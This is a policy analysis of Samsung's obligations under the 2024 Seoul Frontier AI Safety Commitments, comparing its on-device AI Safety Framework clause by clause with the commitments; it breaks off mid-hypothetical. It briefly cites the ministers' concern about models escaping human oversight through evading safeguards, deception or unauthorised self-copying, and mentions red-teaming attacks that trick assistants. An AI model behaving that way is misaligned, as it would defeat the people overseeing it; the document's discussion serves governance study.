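# Samsung and the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments: what it promised, what it published, and what Korean law now requires

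## What Samsung signed in Seoul in May 2024

Samsung Electronics was one of the sixteen companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. The Commitments are voluntary promises about the most capable AI models. The central promise is to publish a safety framework, a document in which a developer explains how it will find, measure and limit severe risks from its models, such as help with building a biological weapon, a major cyberattack or the loss of human control over an AI system. The signatories had until a summit in France in February 2025 to publish their frameworks. Samsung's framework concerns AI on consumer devices.

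The British and South Korean governments announced the Commitments on the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, which they co-hosted. The summit was the second in a series of international meetings that began at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. All 28 governments at Bletchley signed a non-binding declaration on AI risks, as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* recounts, and several developers agreed to let the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, examine their models before release. In Seoul, the hosts added innovation and inclusion to the agenda and obtained more detailed promises from companies.

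Developers had been publishing safety frameworks since September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a non-profit that studies dangerous abilities in AI models. In such a framework, the developer sets a threshold in advance, a level of capability or risk beyond which a model is unacceptable without added safeguards. It then tests its models against that threshold. If a model crosses it, the developer applies mitigations, which are measures that lower the risk, such as retraining the model or restricting who can use it. Setting the threshold early matters because a company with a finished model and a launch date has a strong incentive to find the risk acceptable. METR (2025) lists four common components: capability thresholds, security for model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run), mitigations at deployment,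 and conditions for halting a release.

### Samsung Electronics and the Samsung group

Samsung Electronics belongs to Samsung Group, South Korea's largest conglomerate. Korean law treats conglomerates as business groups, which are sets of affiliated companies under common control. Koreans call the family-run ones chaebol. The Korea Fair Trade Commission, the competition regulator, designates the large groups every year. For 2026 it named 102 groups with assets of at least 5 trillion won each, comprising 3,538 companies, according to Asia Business Daily's *The Era of 100 Large Business Groups Begins*. All of them have disclosure duties, and the 47 with assets above 12 trillion won are also barred from cross-shareholding between affiliates. The Korea Times' *Internal trading by top 10 chaebols account for 70% of disclosed transactions* (2025) put trade between affiliates within the ten largest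 chaebol at 193 trillion won that year.

The signatory, Samsung Electronics, had 308 subsidiaries at the end of 2025, according to its *2025 Business Report*. It has four main businesses: a device division (phones, televisions, appliances), a chip division, the screen maker Samsung Display, and the car-electronics and audio company Harman. Its major shareholder is Samsung Life Insurance, a sister company, which together with related parties holds 21.16% of the voting shares. In 2024, the year Samsung signed, the device division had revenue of 174.9 trillion won and the chip division 111.1 trillion, out of a total of 300.9 trillion, according to Samsung Electronics' *2026 Interim Business Report* (2026). A boom in memory chips has since reversed the order, and in the first quarter of 2026 chips brought in 81.7 trillion won and devices 52.7 trillion.

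Samsung Electronics was the only Samsung company to sign the Commitments. Samsung SDS, the group's IT services company, did not sign.

### The text of the Commitments

AGORA, a public archive of AI policy documents, reproduces the short text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). In the opening paragraph, the signatories promise to publish a safety framework. Eight numbered commitments follow, in three groups called outcomes, and a closing note defines terms. The whole text applies to "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. The signatories may change their approach as the science develops, provided they publish the changes and the reasons for them.

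The first outcome is that companies "effectively identify, assess and manage risks", and five of the eight commitments fall under it. Under Commitment I, a company assesses the risks of its models throughout their life, always before deployment and "as appropriate" before and during training. The assessment should consider what the model can do, where people will use it, and how well the safeguards hold up against foreseeable use and misuse. It should also consider, as appropriate, the findings of independent evaluators and of the company's home government. The closing note defines the home government as that of the country where the company is headquartered, which for Samsung is South Korea.

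Commitments III and V concern safeguards. In III the company promises to explain how it will choose and apply mitigations that keep risk within its thresholds, such as changes to a system's behavior and strong security for unreleased model weights. In V it promises to keep investing in its ability to do all this, to check whether its mitigations are still adequate, and to contribute to international standards and the science of risk assessment. The second outcome, accountability, has one commitment, VI, in which the company promises to set up internal governance for the first five commitments, keep it under review, and assign people, responsibilities and enough resources to the work.

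### Thresholds and the promise to stop

The other commitments depend on Commitment II, under which the company sets out thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. The company checks whether a model has crossed these thresholds and monitors how close it is to doing so. In setting them, the company should take input from trusted actors, including its home government as appropriate. The thresholds should fit the international agreements that this government has joined. The company should also explain how it arrived at the thresholds and give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose an intolerable risk.

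Companies can base their thresholds on a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place, the setting in which people use the model, or a mixture of these. The closing note sets one firm limit: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." A general statement that a company will not release harmful AI would therefore fall short, since nobody could use it to tell whether a given model had breached a threshold.

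The commitments do not define "severe risks". The best official guide is the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which ministers from 27 countries, including South Korea, and the European Union signed the next day. The statement appears in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The ministers named two sources of severe risk. One is a model that could meaningfully help non-state actors develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons. The other is a model able or inclined to escape human oversight, whether by getting around safeguards, by manipulation and deception, or by copying and adapting itself without human permission. The ministers also planned to work with companies and researchers on where to set thresholds, and hoped to have proposals ready before the French summit. A company drafting its framework in the second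 half of 2024 therefore knew roughly which dangers concerned governments, but had no agreed numerical thresholds to use.

Under Commitment IV, the company describes in advance the process it will follow if a model reaches a threshold. It continues to develop and deploy the model only if it judges that the risk left after mitigation would stay below the threshold. If no mitigation can achieve that, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

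A hypothetical case shows how Commitments II and IV work together. Suppose a developer sets its threshold at a model that could guide a person with basic scientific training through making a dangerous pathogen, and its testers find that a new model can do this. The developer retrains the model to refuse such requests, adds filters, and asks the testers to try again. If they now fail, the residual risk is below the threshold and work may continue. If they still succeed, and no other measure the developer tries prevents it, the developer has promised to stop developing the model and not to release it. A company that discovers the danger halfway through training would therefore have to stop there.

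Outside experts praised this part of the Commitments most directly. The UK government's press release accompanying the signing, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcoming the promise to halt models that present extreme risks until their makers can make them safe. Beth Barnes, the head of METR, described the thresholds as "red lines" that the world needs to agree on.

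The weakness is that each company sets its own thresholds, runs or commissions the tests, and decides whether the residual risk is low enough. A developer could set a threshold so high that no model would reach it. The expectations attached to Commitment II offer some protection, because a company that has to explain its reasoning and give concrete examples exposes an implausible threshold to ridicule. That protection depends on the company publishing its explanations.

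### Transparency and outsiders

This makes the third outcome, transparency towards outsiders, important. In Commitment VII, companies promise to be publicly transparent about how they are carrying out the first six commitments, with two exceptions. A company may withhold information that would increase risk if published, such as the exact prompts that got a model to give weapons advice. It may also withhold sensitive commercial information if disclosing it would be out of proportion to the benefit to society. The second exception is much looser than the first, because the company itself weighs its trade secrets against the public's interest. Computer Weekly therefore described the transparency commitment as limited.

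A company should still share information it keeps from the public with trusted actors such as its home government, in more detail and as appropriate. Samsung could therefore have told the Korean authorities much more than it told anyone else, and a reader of its public documents could not tell. Public silence is weak evidence about what the company does privately, but it is good evidence about whether the company kept the public part of the promise, because neither exception excuses a company from publishing a framework at all.

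Under Commitment VIII, companies are to explain how, "if at all", governments, civil society, academics and the public take part in assessing the risks of their models, judging whether the safety framework is adequate, and checking whether the company follows it. The words "if at all" weaken the commitment considerably, because a company that consults nobody can fulfil it by admitting as much. An honest admission would still be more useful to an outside reader than silence.

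### The list of best practices

The signatories also promise to implement eight practices, which are listed before the numbered commitments. They are to have both staff and outsiders red-team their systems for severe and novel threats, which means deliberately attacking or misusing the systems to find weaknesses. They are to work towards sharing information, and to invest in cybersecurity and in safeguards against disloyal insiders to prevent the theft of unreleased model weights. They promise rewards or other incentives for third parties who find and report vulnerabilities. They are also to develop ways for users to recognise AI-generated sound and images, and to report publicly what their models can do, where they fail and which uses are appropriate. Finally, they promise to research the risks AI poses to society and to apply frontier AI to the world's greatest challenges.

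Much of this is ordinary good practice for a technology company, and several items, such as labels for synthetic images or payments for reported security flaws, make as much sense for a phone maker as for a developer of very large models. But the list is only loosely connected to the rest of the document. The transparency promise in Commitment VII covers only Commitments I to VI, so a company does not have to publish a general account of its progress on the best practices, apart from the reports on its models that the list mentions. A company also cannot meet the central promise by doing well on the list, because the safety framework has to focus on severe risks and follow the numbered commitments.

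### Signatories, deadline and enforcement

Nine of the sixteen first signatories are American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Cohere is Canadian, and Mistral AI is French. G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute are from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai is from China. The other two, Samsung Electronics and the internet company Naver, are South Korean.

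The British press release carries enthusiastic statements from people at thirteen of the sixteen signatories, but none from Samsung, Naver or Mistral AI. Samsung's executive chairman, Lee Jae-yong, did address the summit by video that day, according to The Korea Times' *Global tech giants call for responsible AI development at Seoul forum* (2024). He promised that the company would take part in international efforts towards safe, innovative and inclusive AI, and called for a global conversation about "minimizing the misuse and maximizing the benefits" of the technology. In the remarks the newspaper quoted, he did not mention thresholds or a safety framework.

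The chip designer Nvidia, the Californian start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI joined later. The UK government's official web page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records their addition on 7 February 2025. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, noted that Nvidia, principally a hardware company, was joining Samsung on the list. The commitments give the deadline only as the French summit. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, dates the deadline to 10 February 2025, the day the AI Action Summit opened in Paris. That was three days after the four companies were added, whereas Samsung, as a first signatory, had almost nine months.

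The text contains no penalties and no provision for a company that misses the date, and it creates no body to collect or check the frameworks. When Computer Weekly asked the British technology ministry when it would push for mandatory commitments, and whether voluntary ones were enough, a spokesperson replied that the agreements "speak for themselves". The questions were reasonable because four major developers had agreed at Bletchley to give the UK's AI Safety Institute access to their models before release, and three of them had not done so by late April 2024, according to Politico. Bengio also wrote in the press release that regulation would have to accompany the Commitments.

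Supporters hoped that publicity would help enforce the Commitments. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, expected them to help the public judge whether individual companies are doing enough for safety. The summits could also have added pressure, since the frameworks were due at the next one, in Paris. But speakers there talked more about the benefits of AI than its risks, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute thought this raised questions about the future of the Seoul goals. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes two new voluntary commitments, on other subjects, that companies endorsed at the following summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) observed that the organising theme had moved from safety to the spread and adoption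 of AI. It is now largely researchers and campaigners who press the signatories to keep their commitments.

### The Seoul AI Business Pledge

On 22 May 2024, one day after it signed the Commitments, Samsung Electronics joined a second, more general promise, the Seoul AI Business Pledge. The two are easy to confuse because several companies signed both in Seoul that week. The companies announced the Pledge at the AI Global Forum, a side event of the summit at the Korea Institute of Science and Technology. According to The Korea Times, the science minister, Lee Jong-ho, described it as a voluntary commitment to develop AI responsibly and share the benefits.

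Fourteen companies signed the Pledge at first, and the American network-equipment maker Cisco followed in August. Six of the fourteen are Korean: Samsung Electronics, Naver, Kakao, KT, SK Telecom and LG AI Research. Only Samsung and Naver had also signed the Commitments, so the other four never promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks. Of the eight foreign companies in the original fourteen, six signed both documents, and the business-software firms Adobe and Salesforce signed only the Pledge.

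The full text, which "The World and Japan" Database's *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024) preserves from the summit website, has three parts, one for each of the summit's themes of safety, innovation and inclusion. The safety part is closest to the Commitments. In it, the companies promise internal risk-management policies that identify vulnerabilities, feed evaluation results back into development, and monitor and respond to safety incidents. They also promise to cooperate on international standards, share good practice in red teaming and work on watermarks or other marks for AI-generated content. The Commitments do not mention incident response.

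The other two parts, innovation and inclusion, have no counterpart in the Commitments. On innovation, the companies promise to keep investing in AI, to support smaller firms and start-ups through joint projects or funds, and to train specialists, for instance through internships. On inclusion, they promise to provide services that improve daily life for socially vulnerable groups and to help developing countries that want to build their own AI capabilities.

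The difference matters a great deal to anyone trying to hold Samsung to account. The Pledge covers AI in general, so it clearly applies to the software in a phone or a television. But it sets no deadline and requires no published document, and its signatories did not promise to define a threshold or to give up a model that proves too dangerous. They recognise the Commitments in one sentence, alongside a United Nations resolution and a code of conduct from the G7's Hiroshima process, and say they will work "in line with these initiatives". A company could satisfy most of the Pledge with a sound internal AI policy, a start-up programme and a watermark on generated images, whereas the Commitments call for a public explanation of when it would refuse to build or release a model.

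## Whether the Commitments cover the models Samsung builds

The Commitments apply only to frontier AI, and on the published evidence Samsung has never built a frontier model. Frontier AI means general-purpose models or systems that can handle many kinds of task and are at least as capable as the best in existence. In the closing note of AGORA's copy, the signatories specify that every mention of a model or system refers to frontier AI alone. A company's promises to set thresholds, assess risks or halt development therefore cover only its frontier models. The Commitments don't require a risk assessment for weaker AI, even if a company puts it into hundreds of millions of phones.

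The definition contains no benchmark score, date or training compute figure, whereas Korea's AI Basic Act has a numerical threshold. It also does not specify who decides whether a model qualifies, which leaves the judgement to the company.

### The Gauss models

When Samsung signed the Commitments, it had one generation of large generative models, called Gauss, which its research division, Samsung Research, had introduced in 2023. Gauss consisted of separate models for language, code and images. The Decoder's *Samsung has a large language model too and it's called Gauss* reported that employees were using them for office work and programming. Samsung had banned outside generative AI tools in May 2023, after staff reportedly typed sensitive data into ChatGPT, and the article suggested that the ban had probably led to Gauss.

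Gauss2 followed on 25 November 2024, less than three months before the safety frameworks were due. Samsung (2024) announced three versions, with Compact for phones and other devices, Balanced for general work, and Supreme for the highest performance. Supreme is a mixture of experts, which uses only the parts of the model best suited to each request. About 60% of the software developers in the device division were using the Gauss coding assistant, and call centres were using Gauss to sort and summarise customer calls. Samsung did not disclose the models' size, which is usually measured by the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training). It said Balanced and Supreme matched or beat leading open-source models, but did not compare them with the best closed models, presumably because the comparison would not have favoured them.

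A year later, the family included Gauss 2.3, Gauss 2.3 Think and Gauss O Flash, according to *Samsung develops its own Agentic AI tools and improves Gauss AI models* (Shaik, 2025). Samsung still used these models mainly inside the company, for instance in a tool that lets employees build AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) from ready-made blocks.

In a disclosure dated 1 January 2026, Samsung (2026) said it had trained its generative AI on about 1 trillion data points. The figure is hard to interpret because Samsung did not break it down by model or define a data point, which could be a fragment of a word or a whole image. Samsung listed translation, image editing and text summaries among the on-device uses.

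The latest information comes from a test version of One UI 9.5, Samsung's phone software. In November 2026 the website SammyGuru examined apps from it and found the name of an unannounced model, Gauss 4 E2B. TecStudio's *One UI 9.5 revela pistas de um modelo Gauss 4* (2026) reports that the code also names Gauss 3.8 3B, GaussA 26B-A4B and several builds of GaussA 30B. If Samsung follows the usual industry convention, which it has not confirmed, "E2B" means about 2 billion effective parameters, and "26B-A4B" means 26 billion in total, of which 4 billion are used for any one request. Gizchina's *One UI 9.5 Reveals Samsung's New Gauss AI Model Tests* (2026) notes that Samsung has not explained what each model is for. One of the apps checks whether a Gauss file is stored on the phone, so Samsung is probably testing at least one of these models as on-device AI. The code also lists two server models,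 Galaxy AI Agent v1 and Galaxy AI Bixby Work v1, whose names don't indicate their size or whose technology they use.

### How far Gauss is from the frontier

Samsung has published no sizes or scores for these 2026 models. The most useful comparison is Samsung Research's own leaderboard, *TRUEBench*, last updated on 24 December 2025, where Gauss2.3 Hybrid came 33rd of 56 models. The benchmark covers office tasks such as drafting, data analysis and translation, in twelve languages, and each answer passes or fails against a checklist.

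| Model | Rank | Overall score | Score in Korean | Published size (billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 1 | 70.73 | 64.72 | none |
| Claude 4.5 Opus (Anthropic) | 5 | 63.41 | 59.44 | none |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview (Google) | 9 | 62.48 | 59.44 | none |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | 19 | 56.84 | 50.00 | 1,000 |
| Qwen3 30B A3B Thinking (Alibaba) | 29 | 50.44 | 44.17 | 30 |
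| DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek) | 32 | 48.79 | 42.22 | 671 |
| Gauss2.3 Hybrid (Samsung) | 33 | 46.58 | 39.72 | none |
| Mistral Large 3 (Mistral AI) | 34 | 45.21 | 41.39 | 675 |

Gauss was 24 points behind the leader overall and 25 behind in Korean, where a Korean company's model might have been expected to do better. GPT-5 nano, a much smaller version of GPT-5, beat it by almost nine points. Samsung designed this test and had no motive to make its own model look weak, so the result is believable. The tasks do not measure whether a model could help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack, but the definition of frontier AI depends on general capability, and a broad test of office work is reasonable evidence of that.

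Frontier models have also advanced since then. The hidden menu in One UI 9.5 includes Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, both newer than any model on the leaderboard, apparently so that Samsung's engineers can compare them with Gauss.

If the names in the code follow the convention, the largest Gauss model among them would have 30 billion parameters, about a thirtieth as many as Kimi K2 Thinking. Size is only a rough guide to capability, since Alibaba's 30-billion-parameter model outscored DeepSeek R1, which is more than twenty times larger. Samsung could also have a bigger model that it has never mentioned, but nothing it has published suggests a model anywhere near the top.

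### The models Samsung buys in

Most of the AI that Samsung's customers use comes from Google. Reuters' *Exclusive-Samsung to double AI mobile devices to 800 million units this year* (2026) described Samsung's Galaxy AI features as "largely powered by Google's Gemini", a family of models. Samsung had put these features on about 400 million phones, tablets and other mobile products by the end of 2025, and its co-CEO TM Roh planned to reach 800 million in 2026. Peers' *Google's Samsung AI Advantage* noted that the features are separate from Google's own Gemini chatbot, which Samsung also preinstalls.

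Samsung also has suppliers other than Google. In January 2026 the AI search service Perplexity was the next addition, according to *삼성vs애플 '손안의 AI'...스마트폰 전쟁 펼쳐진다* (남궁, 2026). Samsung's February announcement, *Galaxy AI Expands Multi-Agent Ecosystem To Give Users More Choice and Flexibility* (2026), describes Galaxy AI as an open system that lets users choose between several agents.

Roh has defended this approach as a strategy. He wrote in July 2026 that the best experience comes from the device that knows its user best, not from the smartest model, according to 장 (2026), *"나를 가장 잘 아는 AI가 중요"… 노태문, 차세대 폴더블폰 대변화 예고*. A company with this strategy has little reason to train a frontier model for its phones.

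### What a signatory without a frontier model owes

Samsung's promise has three possible readings. The first is that Samsung has no obligations for the models it makes, because none is a frontier model. The second is that every signatory had to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, whatever it builds. The third is that the promise will take effect when Samsung trains or deploys a frontier model.

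It is hard to argue that the duties to assess and limit risk extend beyond frontier models. The Commitments plainly state that every reference to AI models means frontier models only, and Samsung's Gauss falls well short of the frontier. Samsung therefore did not break the Commitments by releasing a small translation model without testing whether it could help someone make a pathogen.

It is less clear whether the same sentence removes the duty to publish. In the opening paragraph, the signatories promise to develop and deploy "their frontier AI models and systems responsibly" and to demonstrate "how they have achieved this" by publishing a framework. Samsung could reasonably argue from this wording that a company with no frontier models has nothing to demonstrate.

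That argument fits the rest of the document badly, though. Sixteen named organisations promised to publish a framework by a deadline, with no exemption for those below the frontier. The argument would also excuse too many signatories. Mistral AI signed too, and its Mistral Large 3 scored slightly below Gauss on Samsung's leaderboard, although Gauss was using an extra reasoning step that Mistral's model was not. If falling behind the leaders exempted a company, the governments would have announced a list of promises without knowing which of them required anything. Samsung itself published a framework and did not claim an exemption.

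A company without a frontier model can also keep this promise easily. It can state that none of its current models qualifies, describe the tests that support this, and set the thresholds and procedures it would apply to a stronger model. A few pages would be enough, and they need not reveal trade secrets.

Knowing why Samsung was on the list would help, but the UK government's web page for the Commitments gives no reason for including any particular company. It describes the signatories only as "Leading AI organisations", a looser category than developers of frontier models. Neither the South Korean government nor Samsung appears to have explained the choice publicly. Samsung may have been invited because South Korea was co-hosting the summit and Samsung is its best-known technology company. But that is a guess, and it does not show whether the hosts saw Samsung as a future frontier developer,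 a seller of other companies' AI, or simply a famous name.

### When the promise would reach a future model

The wording gives good reason to think the Commitments also cover models Samsung has not yet built. Companies are to monitor how close a model is to a threshold and describe the processes they "intend to follow" if it reaches one. The text has no expiry date. If Samsung began training a frontier model in 2027, the promises about risk would apply to it.

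The risk measures would also apply early. Risk assessment is due "as appropriate, before and during training", and the thresholds have to exist before anyone can check a model against them. A company that waited until it had a finished frontier model before writing its framework would already have missed part of what it promised, which is a practical reason for asking every signatory to publish in advance. The best reading of the text is that Samsung committed to publishing a framework by February 2025 and to applying the risk measures once it sets out to train a frontier model.

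The moving definition leaves a gap. "The most advanced models" improve every few months, so a company that stays a year or two behind never reaches the frontier, however capable its models become. Gauss2.3 Hybrid narrowly outscored DeepSeek V3, a well-regarded model from December 2024, so Samsung may by now have something comparable to the best models of May 2024, when the Commitments were signed. If the definition were fixed at that date, Gauss might fall within it. But the text sets no date, and it more naturally means the most advanced models at the time a company develops or deploys its own. A Samsung model could therefore pose a danger that ministers in Seoul worried about without triggering the Commitments, because other companies' models had become more capable still.

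For now, Samsung seems more interested in specialised models. *삼성전자, 미스트랄 AI 4.7조 원 투자 주도…반도체 AI 모델 개발* (김, 2026) reports that Samsung led a 3 billion euro investment round in Mistral AI in September 2026, and that the two companies agreed to develop a model for the semiconductor industry. A model that only helped engineers make chips would not be general-purpose, so it would fall outside the definition. The Commitments could apply, however, if the companies adapted a general-purpose model of frontier strength.

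### Products built on another company's model

Samsung may already count as a frontier AI company in another way, because it deploys Google's models. The Commitments cover deployment as well as development, and they apply to "systems" as well as models. The word "systems" is broad enough to include a product built around another company's model. The Commitments also allow companies to base their thresholds on deployment contexts and safeguards, and Samsung controls both on its own phones.

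The main obstacle to applying Samsung's promises to Gemini is that the signatories made promises about "their" frontier models and systems. Gemini belongs to Google, which signed the same document and promised a framework for it. Only the original developer can take several of the measures, such as assessing risk during training or protecting unreleased model weights.

Whether the Commitments apply probably depends on the product. The Gemini chatbot is Google's system even when it comes preinstalled on a Galaxy phone. A Galaxy feature that translates a call or edits a photo is Samsung's product, but it does one job and is not general-purpose AI. It also may not use a frontier model, since some of Google's models, such as Gemini Nano, are small enough to run on the phone. The strongest candidate for coverage would be a general assistant that Samsung designs and sells under its own name, built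 on one of Google's most capable models and able to act across a user's apps. It could reasonably be called Samsung's system, and its capabilities could match those of frontier models.

For such an assistant, Samsung could fairly leave testing the underlying model to Google. It would still have to examine what it had added, such as access to messages and payments, and how someone might misuse the combination. Roh accepted something close to this in his July article, writing that as more AI services enter people's daily lives, Samsung should take responsibility for making sure they all work safely. However, he was describing a principle of product design and did not connect it to Samsung's promise in Seoul.

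## The safety framework Samsung published, tested against the Commitments

In February 2025, Samsung published its *AI Safety Framework*, a five-page document about on-device AI, meaning AI that runs on a phone or an appliance instead of in a data centre. It describes how Samsung checks its data and tests its models for bias, toxic language and false answers. The Commitments had set a different subject, and the framework does not name any severe risk, set a threshold, or describe a situation in which Samsung would stop developing a model.

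### Date and revisions

The framework has no date or version number. The earliest stored copy is from 12 February 2025, the day after the Paris summit closed. In its latest sustainability report, Samsung (2026) dates the framework to February 2025 and links the announcement to its participation in the summit. Samsung's chief technology officer, Cheun Kyung-whoon, was due to attend, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung, Naver executives to attend AI Action Summit in Paris next week* (2025). If the deadline was 10 February, as the ITU says, Samsung met it or missed it by at most two days, which is too little to matter.

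A copy of Samsung's framework from 17 November 2025 shows no changes. The company's AI ethics page still linked to the framework when last updated on 26 June 2026, and Samsung does not appear to have announced a new version. The Commitments do not require regular revisions, but Samsung released several new models and began offering software agents in the sixteen months to June 2026. Another signatory, xAI, replaced its first draft, dated 10 February 2025, with a framework that took effect on 30 June 2026. In it, xAI (2026) promises periodic reviews and expects significant changes as its models improve.

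### Which AI the framework covers

Samsung opens its framework by explaining that consumer electronics increasingly contain on-device AI, so it wants to protect users' privacy, keep the AI reliable and guard against malicious attacks. These are natural concerns for a company that sells phones and refrigerators. A translation feature that garbles a medical instruction can hurt a customer even if it has none of the abilities that worried ministers in Seoul.

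The framework is limited to on-device AI, so read literally, it leaves out the models most likely to approach the frontier. A phone has far less memory and computing power than a data centre, so the models that run on it have to be small. Larger models usually run on servers, and at Samsung these presumably include Gauss2 Supreme, the most capable version it had announced when the framework was due. The framework would also leave out any Galaxy feature that sends a user's request to Google's servers.

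The wording is inconsistent, however. Samsung writes that "each AI model" undergoes a safety assessment, without limiting this to on-device models, and its 2026 sustainability report describes the verification process as a company-wide standard. Samsung may well test its server models the same way, but a reader cannot be sure.

Much of the framework describes things Samsung was already doing. By November 2024, Samsung listed an AI red team, model cards and data cards in a summary of its work on AI ethics. A model card is a standard document describing a model's purpose, tests and limits, and a data card does the same for a dataset. In the 2026 report, Samsung says it created the framework by further systematising its existing arrangements. This probably explains why the framework matches the Commitments so poorly. Samsung had designed those arrangements around the three headings of its AI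 ethics principles, fairness, transparency and accountability, before it had been asked about thresholds.

### How Samsung checks data and tests models

The framework consists of two processes and four supporting components. One process, data and model governance, starts when Samsung acquires or collects data. Staff specify the data they need, assess its quality and risks, monitor the acquisition, verify the data and keep records. They then register the dataset and track it with a data card. For models, Samsung uses model cards, evaluations and a checklist of safety principles, and assesses each model's fairness, transparency and accountability.

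The other process, safety evaluation and red teaming, is more relevant to the Commitments. Samsung uses publicly available safety benchmarks to measure its models' toxicity, bias, truthfulness and general reliability. A red team also attacks the models. The work builds on the procedure Samsung already used for software security and has four phases.

In the planning phase, the evaluators meet the developers of the model and the surrounding system, decide which threats are plausible, and set the goals, scope and resources of the tests. In the analysis and design phase, they assess the model's risks, then choose the benchmarks and one or more models to compare it with. The red team studies the system's security requirements and designs its attacks.

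In the evaluation and testing phase, the evaluators compare the model with the reference models, while the red team works in an isolated environment so that its attacks cannot disturb live products. They use manual and automated tests and send interim reports to the developers, who can comment on the goals and the results. In the last phase, operation and maintenance, the evaluators issue final reports and plan a re-assessment to check that the weaknesses they found have been addressed. Before the re-assessment, the developers consider mitigations, "such as retraining models or selecting a more safe model to deploy", and adopt the one they find most appropriate.

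This is a sensible way to test a product. The re-assessment is especially useful, because a fix for one weakness often fails or creates another. But the people who built the model also choose the remedy. Samsung does not say what result a model needs to pass the re-assessment, who decides whether it has passed, or whether Samsung can release the product before the outcome is known. The name "operation and maintenance" does not make clear whether customers are already using the model by then.

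The four components support these processes. "Model and system" covers regular evaluation throughout a model's life, "data platform" covers secure handling of data, "tools" covers the software for monitoring and testing, and "AI governance" covers internal policies on the use of data and models. An operational team monitors how the framework works in practice. The AI Strategy Team works with other departments to manage the processes for data, models and safety, and updates them when laws change. Samsung does not state whether either team can block a release.

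The framework also contains a figure showing its structure. Samsung's 2026 report has a chart of the same structure, with a short description of each of the two processes and four components. The chart adds a few details, including assessments of the impact on fundamental rights and a management system that runs from product planning to disposal. It includes no severe risks or thresholds.

### The clause-by-clause test

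The table compares the framework with the opening promise of the Commitments and with each of the eight numbered commitments.

| Commitment | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Opening promise: publish a framework focused on severe risks by the Paris summit | Partly met | Samsung published a framework at about the right time, but on other risks |
| I. Assess risks throughout a model's life | Partly met | Samsung assesses every model and repeats its evaluations, but mentions no severe risks or independent evaluators |
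| II. Set thresholds for intolerable risk | Absent | No level of capability or risk would make a model unacceptable |
| III. Explain how mitigations will keep risk within the thresholds | Partly met | Samsung names two mitigations and a re-assessment, but no limit to aim for and no protection for model weights |
| IV. Set out what happens if a model reaches a threshold | Absent | There is no such procedure and no promise to halt |
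| V. Keep improving risk assessment and mitigation | Partly met | Samsung re-tests after a fix and updates its processes when laws change, but promises no investment in better methods |
| VI. Set up governance, roles and resources | Partly met | Two teams have responsibilities, but Samsung gives no resources, review schedule or final decision-maker |
| VII. Be publicly transparent about I to VI | Partly met | The processes are public, but no test results are |
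| VIII. Explain how outsiders take part, if at all | Absent | Samsung describes no role for outsiders and does not say that they have none |

Samsung fully meets none of the eight commitments, partly meets five and omits three. This count is fairly generous, as a stricter reader could call Commitment III omitted rather than partly met because Samsung has no thresholds. Samsung comes closest to meeting Commitment VI, since it at least identifies the responsible teams.

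Samsung has apparently never built a frontier model, so these gaps in the document do not mean that it has broken eight promises. The opening promise, to publish, is the most important row in the table because it is the one that most plausibly applied to Samsung in February 2025.

The framework's most serious gap is therefore its omission of severe risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says that such frameworks currently concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, on cyberattacks, and on AI models acting autonomously. Samsung mentions none of these. It refers to "security threats" only when discussing attacks on its own models, such as tricking an assistant into misbehaving, while the Commitments also cover the use of a model to attack others.

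Samsung has since moved a little closer. Its ethics page, updated in June 2026, lists the generative AI risks Samsung evaluates, including misuse of a model's output and "dangerous information". Samsung does not define that phrase, which could cover instructions for making a pathogen but could just as well mean bad advice about household chemicals.

The framework also omits protection of model weights. Under "data platform," Samsung promises only to secure the data it uses to train and run models. The omission matters less for on-device AI than for a large model on a server, because once a model ships on millions of phones, Samsung can encrypt the file but cannot keep every copy on its own premises. However, the Commitments are about unreleased weights, which Samsung also has. Samsung's 2026 report does describe protections for other confidential information, including annual security inspections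 for its semiconductor technology, executives in charge of protecting it, and email filters that stop client information from leaving the company. xAI, by comparison, lists encryption, access controls and real-time monitoring specifically for its model weights.

The framework also mentions no independent evaluator, university or government body, and Samsung plans its tests through "internal review". *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) reports that two other signatories, Anthropic and G42, promised to commission outside reviews of whether they are following their own frameworks. Samsung did not have to make the same promise, but its framework does not even state that all its testing is internal. Samsung accepts outside reports of security flaws in its products through a public website, but the framework does not extend this to dangerous abilities in an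 AI model.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded twelve other companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, many drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave them low scores. The commitments were often too vague for readers to predict a company's decisions or tell whether it had kept its word. Vagueness alone therefore does not set Samsung apart. But a company that names biological weapons as a risk and defines its threshold poorly has at least addressed the subject, and critics can ask it to be more precise.

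### A model that fails a dangerous-knowledge test

A hypothetical case shows what difference a threshold makes. Suppose Samsung is preparing a new model for a phone assistant and gives it a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology knowledge. The new model scores 70%, while the reference model, an older one that Samsung uses for comparison, scores 55%. The new model is therefore worse for safety, because it contains more information that could help someone cause harm.

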